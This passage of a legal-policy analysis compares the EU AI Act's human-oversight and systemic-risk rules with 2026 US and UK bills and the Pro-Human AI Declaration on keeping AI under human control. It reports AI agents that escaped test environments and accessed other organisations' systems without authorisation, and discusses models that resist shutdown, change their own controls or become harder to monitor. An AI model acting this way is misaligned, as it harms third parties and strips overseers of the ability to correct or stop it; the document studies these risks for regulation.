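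The two regimes also treat human oversight differently. The Code lists the level of human oversight as one of many factors that can make a model riskier. A signatory should consider that customers may leave the model to work unsupervised for days, but the Code does not require the signatory to make customers supervise the model.

Within the company, "oversight" has yet another meaning. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities supervise how the company handles risk, while the overseer in Article 14 monitors an AI system.

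A product can come under both sets of rules or neither. If the bank's CV-sorting program runs on one of the most advanced models, Article 14 covers the program and Article 55 covers the model. A coding agent that runs on a less capable model is usually outside both. If such an agent deleted a customer's files and ignored commands to stop, its provider might have to pay damages but would not have breached either article.

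### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, test their models and order them to reduce risks, as Cornelißen explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before ordering a measure, it usually holds talks in which the provider can offer its own commitments.

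A recall goes well beyond the stop button in Article 14, but it does not amount to control over the model, which can still run on the developer's own computers after it is taken off the EU market.

The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to the Reuters report *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (Dunya News, 2026). In September, Cornelißen reports, a journalist asked a Commission spokesman about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The spokesman replied that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models "under control", and mentioned recalls as a possibility in extreme cases.

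Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) calls the events "loss-of-control incidents" and notes that the panel,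 a group of independent experts, contributed questions. The Commission thus already uses the Code's term in enforcement, although Article 55 does not contain it.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

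It is disputed whether it could do so, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research and development before a product's release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that this exemption also covers models. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

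The Commission's reading has some support in the text, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from development. If the research exemption excluded everything before a model's release, "development" would cover little more than further work on models already on the market. The argument is strong for a model that the provider later released, since the provider should have assessed the risks of developing it, but much weaker for a model that never left the laboratory. The Commission treats some internal uses as covered, such as processes essential for providing a service to others, but an isolated test is hard to fit into that category.

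Even if the Commission wins this dispute, it will depend heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk reports on, The Future Society and other organisations urge the EU to develop its own capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results. The EU has started to do this; by September, its cybersecurity agency was testing models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cornelißen.

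### Two tools or one concern

The Act's separate rules for these models can count for or against a general requirement of human control. On one view, the legislators considered the danger that a model might act against human intent and chose to address it differently. They placed the duty on different companies, started it earlier, gave enforcement to the Commission, and required risk management where Article 14 requires oversight. On this view, a judge who extended Article 14 to cover such models would be overriding the legislators' choice.

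The inference has limits. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the article on human oversight, but legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models only during the negotiations, so the division may partly reflect when they wrote each part. They also never mentioned loss of control in the binding text. They wrote rules for systemic risk in general, and the Code's drafters later specified how those rules apply to loss of control.

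On the other view, both regimes address the same concern. Virkkunen said in a speech in October that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Recital 27 supports this view, because it applies the principle of human agency and oversight to models as well as systems. The regimes also complement each other in practice, since an overseer can stop a program safely only if the model inside it does not work around the command.

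The rules probably share a common concern, but it appears to be about harm. The Code treats loss of control as a risk, like biological weapons, that providers must reduce to an acceptable level. If the legislators had valued human control for its own sake, they would probably have forbidden providers to give it up, however small the expected harm. The second inference therefore fits the reading of Article 14 as a safety rule better than the reading of it as a principle of human primacy.

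The two inferences are compatible, because legislators can pursue one aim through two separate rules. The choice to use separate rules matters more to a court deciding how far Article 14 reaches, and it counts against a wide reading. The common aim is more useful to a legislature, which could cite the two articles together as evidence that EU law already treats human control as part of safety, both when models are developed and when AI systems are used.

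Article 55 is a better precedent than Article 14 for control over the system. It covers the right companies and the right stage of a model's life, and an authority can order changes. A legislature would still have to turn the Code's description of a risk into a duty, for example by requiring developers to show, before they give a model access to the internet, that they can shut it down.

Neither regime covers **collective human control**. The Code's categories include risks to society as a whole, and the drafters give damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power as examples. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. So if a country gradually handed its benefit decisions to thousands of ordinary programs, no provider would have to assess the effect on the country.

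## How laws that demand human control outright are drafted

In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed duties of this kind, and in some cases bans on AI that nobody could control. None of their bills had become law by early December.

The proposals also do not appear to build on Article 14. ControlAI's draft of the British bill mentions neither the article nor the AI Act. Nor does the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles with more than 900 individual signatories, or the summaries released by the sponsors of the two main American bills. Politicians can borrow a rule without citing it, and an American sponsor has little to gain from naming a European source. But the proposals also have a different structure. Article 14 applies because of what people use a system for, whereas most of these proposals apply because of what an AI can do.

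### Bills in the US Congress

The Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has the title that comes closest to a general requirement of human control. When Stan (2026) described the bill in late September in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, Khanna had shared only a summary and was still planning to introduce it.

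The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve, meaning each version helps build a more capable successor. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license training as well as deployment, and independent auditors inside every leading lab would report to it.

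The part about shutdown controls would write into law Recital 73's non-binding idea that a system should have constraints it cannot override. Khanna also wants criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches or logs. Article 14 has no equivalent, because its drafters worried about overseers trusting the machine too much, not about engineers switching off the safeguards.

Where self-improvement begins is hard to define, since engineers at AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments. A rival proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would measure the practice before anyone bans it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the act would direct a federal testing centre to track how far AI systems develop their successors on their own. Evaluators could ask companies how much of this work no human had reviewed, and the answers would help show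 whether a duty of human review is realistic.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September without its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026) and unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

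Their bill defines an AI as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Only the last criterion concerns control. Under the performance criterion, even a perfectly obedient system would be illegal if it matched humans at enough tasks, and a regulator who read "broad range" loosely might conclude that companies already sell such systems.

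The sponsors have also described how the bill treats shutdown in two ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban. In the summary, the agency instead supervises the removal of that ability. If a lab's model resisted shutdown in a test, the lab might have to destroy it under the first version but could repair it under the second.

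Critics of such a ban can object that other countries would overtake the United States. Under both bills, the government should respond by seeking international agreements and using export controls. That response depends on a willing president, and at the United Nations in September, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

Sanders's better reply to the charge that the bill is extreme is that it would hold AI companies to their own promises. His office points out that Meta promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. These promises support the pause more than the permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

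The AI Kill Switch Act is the American bill closest to Article 14's stop-button provision. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that top AI companies would have to build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could then order them to use it on models that the government considered too dangerous. Penalties would reach $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. After certain incidents, companies would also have to preserve records, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so that investigators could work out what happened.

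This bill sets no limit on capability, so a company could build as powerful a model as it liked if it could turn the model off. Supporters deny that the duty would slow the industry down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," arguing that customers will trust companies that can stop their agents. But drivers know that their brakes work because they use them every day, and a company may never have shut down its leading model in earnest, so a law of this kind would need to require regular drills.

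### Sobel's bill and the British government

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat a system could pose to the state, not by a measure of its intelligence. The definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, defines loss of control by what people can no longer do to a model.

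Nobody can safely test whether an AI could defeat the army, so the draft also regulates what it calls precursors. These include computing power and four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The draft bans automated AI research. It also makes it an offence to recklessly risk developing superintelligence, and courts would presume a substantial risk if someone's work had materially improved one of the four skills. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could pay £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of the model.

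Human control appears mainly in the draft's definitions. An AI has one of the skills if it can use that skill without "meaningful human direction or control", and a person's perfunctory involvement does not count as direction or control. Automated research falls under the ban only if the AI shapes the goals, designs or methods and no natural person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A lab could therefore let AI do nearly all its research as long as somebody signed off on every stage. The draft does not exclude perfunctory approval here, which is a serious gap because people supervising a coding agent missed many hidden defects.

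A court trying a developer for recklessness would have to consider the precautions the developer had taken, but not those designed to manage a superintelligence's risks instead of preventing its development. A working off switch would therefore do little for the defence. Sobel argues for the bill in PoliticsHome, saying that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's methods, nobody will control it, because it will resist shutdown and copy and improve itself. If he is right, a duty to control the system would come too late, which explains why the bill leaves out precautions that only manage its risks.

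The government does not support the bill and considers it the wrong approach, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is open to narrower measures against national security risks. In January, the government told the House of Lords that people still debate how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In July, it pointed to the work of its AI Security Institute and to a planned bill on regulation for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

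ControlAI's definition answers part of the objection, since a judge would not have to decide what intelligence is. Doubts about whether superintelligence is possible are also a weak argument against a ban on superintelligence alone, because banning something impossible does almost no harm. The harm would come from banning the precursors. A security firm that trained a model to break into its clients' networks, so that the clients could fix the weaknesses, would be improving one of the four skills. Good intentions would not be a defence, so its engineers could be prosecuted for an offence that carries a life sentence.

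More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September asking him to support the bill. They also want him to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to pursue an international agreement. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Supporters have also tried other routes. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes Sobel's proposal to add a last-resort power to shut down data centres to a cybersecurity bill. Mansfield's *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (2026) reported on 26 October that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would call for binding limits in the House of Commons that evening.

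### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Of these texts, only *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers all three senses of human control. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, a coalition wrote it in a series of workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, who worked in Donald Trump's White House; and Susan Rice, who worked in Barack Obama's.

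Under the "Meaningful Human Control" principle, people should have the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Article 14 also covers understanding and overriding, but this principle applies to every AI system and includes the power to forbid one. Powerful systems must have an off switch, and nobody may design an AI to resist shutdown or improve itself autonomously. Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development unless it is obvious that people can control them.

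The Declaration goes furthest on collective human control, and the AI Act has no comparable provision. It states that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" and that changes to work, society and civic life require democratic support. It also opposes developments that would irreversibly limit people's control over their future.

These principles are not binding. The signatories agree only with their "spirit", as the Future of Life Institute puts it, and America's main trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, used the same word in a separate statement. This loose agreement probably helped Bannon and Rice to sign the same document, but it makes the Declaration poor evidence that they would agree on a law. For example, one supporter of democratic choice might want Congress to approve AI in benefit offices, while another might want each town to vote on it, and both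 positions fit the principle.

The Declaration's website cites a poll in which 80% of 1,004 likely American voters preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, to fast and lightly regulated AI. The poll shows that the aim is popular, but not how much accuracy or convenience people would give up for it, because the choice did not include that trade-off.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

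Diplomats have far more experience than legislators with the phrase "meaningful human control". For 13 years, governments at the United Nations in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum urged these governments to open talks on a binding treaty at a conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute, a forum sponsor. The governments have since decided to start drafting rules, but there is still no binding treaty, and the United States and Russia have long resisted one.

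The American debate shows why a few words can take so long to draft. Existing Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Suppose an officer studies an area in the morning and, in the afternoon, releases a drone that chooses its own targets. He has used judgement, but whether he has meaningful control over the attack depends on what he knew about the area, how long the drone flies and whether he can call it back.

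Two bills from 2026 would write stricter requirements into federal law. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) says the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would ensure "meaningful human control" over lethal autonomous systems. Axios reports that the bill exempts missile defence. This is presumably because an incoming missile may leave no time for anyone to approve the response. In the Senate, Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, which would turn "meaningful human control" into design standards and testing requirements, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

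The history suggests that a general standard of control is easy to agree on until somebody has to apply it. Governments disagree about when the person must act, what she must know and whether she must approve each target, but they can postpone those questions by calling for "meaningful" human control. The word "effectively" in Article 14 leaves similar questions open. But the EU's standards bodies, Commission and courts will eventually have to answer them, while a treaty has no such bodies unless the states create them.

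The comparison may be too pessimistic for civilian AI, since governments in Geneva are negotiating limits on their own armies and usually find it easier to restrict companies. Aguirre reports that a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway jointly declared in September that people must keep control of AI. If these countries wrote a law together, they would face the same questions about timing and knowledge as the weapons negotiators.

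### Who must do what, and when

| | Who is bound | What triggers the rule | When it applies | What people must be able to do | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Providers, with related duties for deployers | A high-risk system | During use | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Khanna's bill | Leading AI companies and their staff | A model that improves itself or changes its own controls | From training onwards | Contain and shut down models, to standards the agency sets | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards |
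| Sanders and Casar's bill | Any person or entity | Human-level performance across many tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | From development onwards | Nothing, because nobody may build the system | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers | A powerful model, with orders if the government finds it too dangerous | Once the model exists | Shut down, throttle or suspend the model | Up to $20 million per violation |
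| Sobel's bill | Anyone, including the Crown | An AI that could defeat the state, or a precursor | From development onwards | Approve each stage of AI-led research | Up to life in prison; £18 million or 10% of turnover for companies |
| Pro-Human Declaration | Nobody, legally | Any AI, with stricter principles for powerful systems | From before development | Understand, guide, forbid, override and shut down AI | None |

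The texts with the harshest penalties require the least of a human overseer. If a forbidden system is clearly defined, a prosecutor can prove that a company built it more easily than that its employees oversaw a permitted system badly. Bans therefore avoid most of the problems with tired or deferential overseers, but their effect depends entirely on which systems the legislature forbids.

Only Article 14 contains much detail about what a person needs in order to oversee a system. The Kill Switch Act would require the company that controls a model to be able to stop it, a duty that the EU lacks. A legislature could combine the two without banning anything.

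### Turning Article 14 into a general clause

The oversight rule can be condensed into a single sentence by joining Article 14(1) to the proportionality wording in its later paragraphs and the deployer's duty to assign an overseer under Article 26:

> Providers shall design high-risk AI systems so that a person the deployer assigns can effectively oversee them, as appropriate and proportionate, while they are in use.

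Four changes would make this a general requirement of human control.

**Dropping "high-risk"** would extend the oversight duty to translation programs, video games and spam filters. The words "appropriate and proportionate" would remain, which limits the effect of the change. A translation program might comply if the user can see the original text and ignore the translation. Lawyers would argue about proportionality for millions of products instead of arguing about whether a system belongs on the high-risk list. Nobody would have to assign an overseer for systems used at home, because the Act does not treat private users as deployers.

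Replacing "while they are in use" with wording that covers the system's whole life would extend the duty to the laboratory. Before a release there is usually no deployer, so the provider would have to assign the overseer. The drafters would also have to name both models and systems, and remove the Act's exemption for research. "Oversee" would take on a new meaning, since during training it could include cutting off internet access, halting a run and going back to an earlier version.

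A duty of human control is harder to apply at the end of a system's life. Once a company has published a model's weights, anybody can download them and run a copy on their own computer. The company cannot shut down those copies, so a strict duty covering a model's whole life would amount to a ban on releasing open models.

**Replacing the assigned overseer with a public authority** gives the job to a body with power over the provider. The authority can order every copy that the provider controls to stop, and no manager can discourage it from intervening, as managers did in the Polish job centres. But it knows less than the assigned overseer about particular cases. If an authority had 200 inspectors for 100,000 systems, each inspector would have to watch 500 systems, with less than half a working day a year for each.

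A government that can switch off any AI could abuse that power, for instance against a program that journalists use to search leaked documents. To guard against this, ControlAI's draft requires the minister to give reasons for an emergency direction, consider less restrictive measures and limit the direction to six months. The minister can renew it only after explaining why to Parliament. A general requirement of human control would need similar limits.

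**Removing the proportionality wording** turns the duty into an absolute one. The result of all four changes is:

> Providers shall design AI models and systems so that a public authority can effectively oversee them from the start of training until nobody runs them any more.

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so if drafters deleted the proportionality wording, the Court of Justice could still strike down or soften a burden that went much further than its purpose required. Even ControlAI keeps proportionality for the precautions that developers must take, though not for the ban on superintelligence.

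### A spam filter, an insulin pump and a self-improving model

Applied to a company's spam filter, the new clause would do more harm than good. To oversee the filter effectively, an official would have to see which emails it blocks, so a rule meant to protect people would give the state access to their correspondence. The original arrangement works better, even with the word "high-risk" removed. An employee can look in the spam folder, rescue a message and turn the filter off, which is as much control as the risk justifies.

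An insulin pump needs both kinds of overseer. The patient or a nurse must be able to respond within minutes if the pump misreads a blood sugar level, and no authority could do this for thousands of patients. But if a software update causes the same error in every pump, the authority should be able to order the manufacturer to withdraw the update. Replacing the nurse with the authority would remove the protection that patients need most often. A remote stop command could also kill patients if sent by mistake, so the drafters would have to restore Article 14's requirement that a system halt in a safe state.

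The self-improving model is the case where the broad clause makes sense. Suppose a lab lets a model redesign its own training and uses it only internally. The existing oversight rule does not apply, because there is no high-risk use and no product on the market. Dropping "high-risk" alone would change nothing while the model stayed in the lab. The broad clause covers the model because it extends the rule to the model's whole life. The authority can also stop the project against management's wishes, which an employee of the lab may not have the power to do.

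How much control this would give people depends on how often a person has to decide. If the model proposed 500 changes a day and each took half an hour to review, the lab would need 250 hours of review a day, or 32 people working eight-hour days. If a person only had to approve each "material stage", as in ControlAI's draft, and a stage lasted a week, she could approve 3,500 changes with one signature.

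Hiring more reviewers also stops helping once the changes are too complicated for any of them to understand. Nobody could then oversee the model effectively, and without the proportionality wording the lab could not reply that it had done what was reasonable, so it would have to stop. An absolute duty to oversee therefore bans whatever people cannot oversee, and for this model the result is much the same as under Khanna's bill. The main difference is that Khanna's bill names the forbidden activity in advance, while under the clause the lab, the authority and eventually a court would have to work out that it is forbidden.

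One sentence cannot work for all three systems, so a workable law would have at least two. The first would keep Article 14's proportionate duty to let users and overseers disregard or stop a system, and could apply to all AI at modest cost. The second would cover only models above a defined level of capability. It would require developers to show, before and during training, that they can halt the model and restore an earlier version, and would let an authority stop developers who cannot.

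Both sentences are addressed to companies that build AI, so neither would give a country collective human control, however broadly the legislature worded it. The Declaration's principle that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions needs a rule for the bodies that delegate. For example, a law could bar ministries from automating a type of decision until parliament has voted to allow it.
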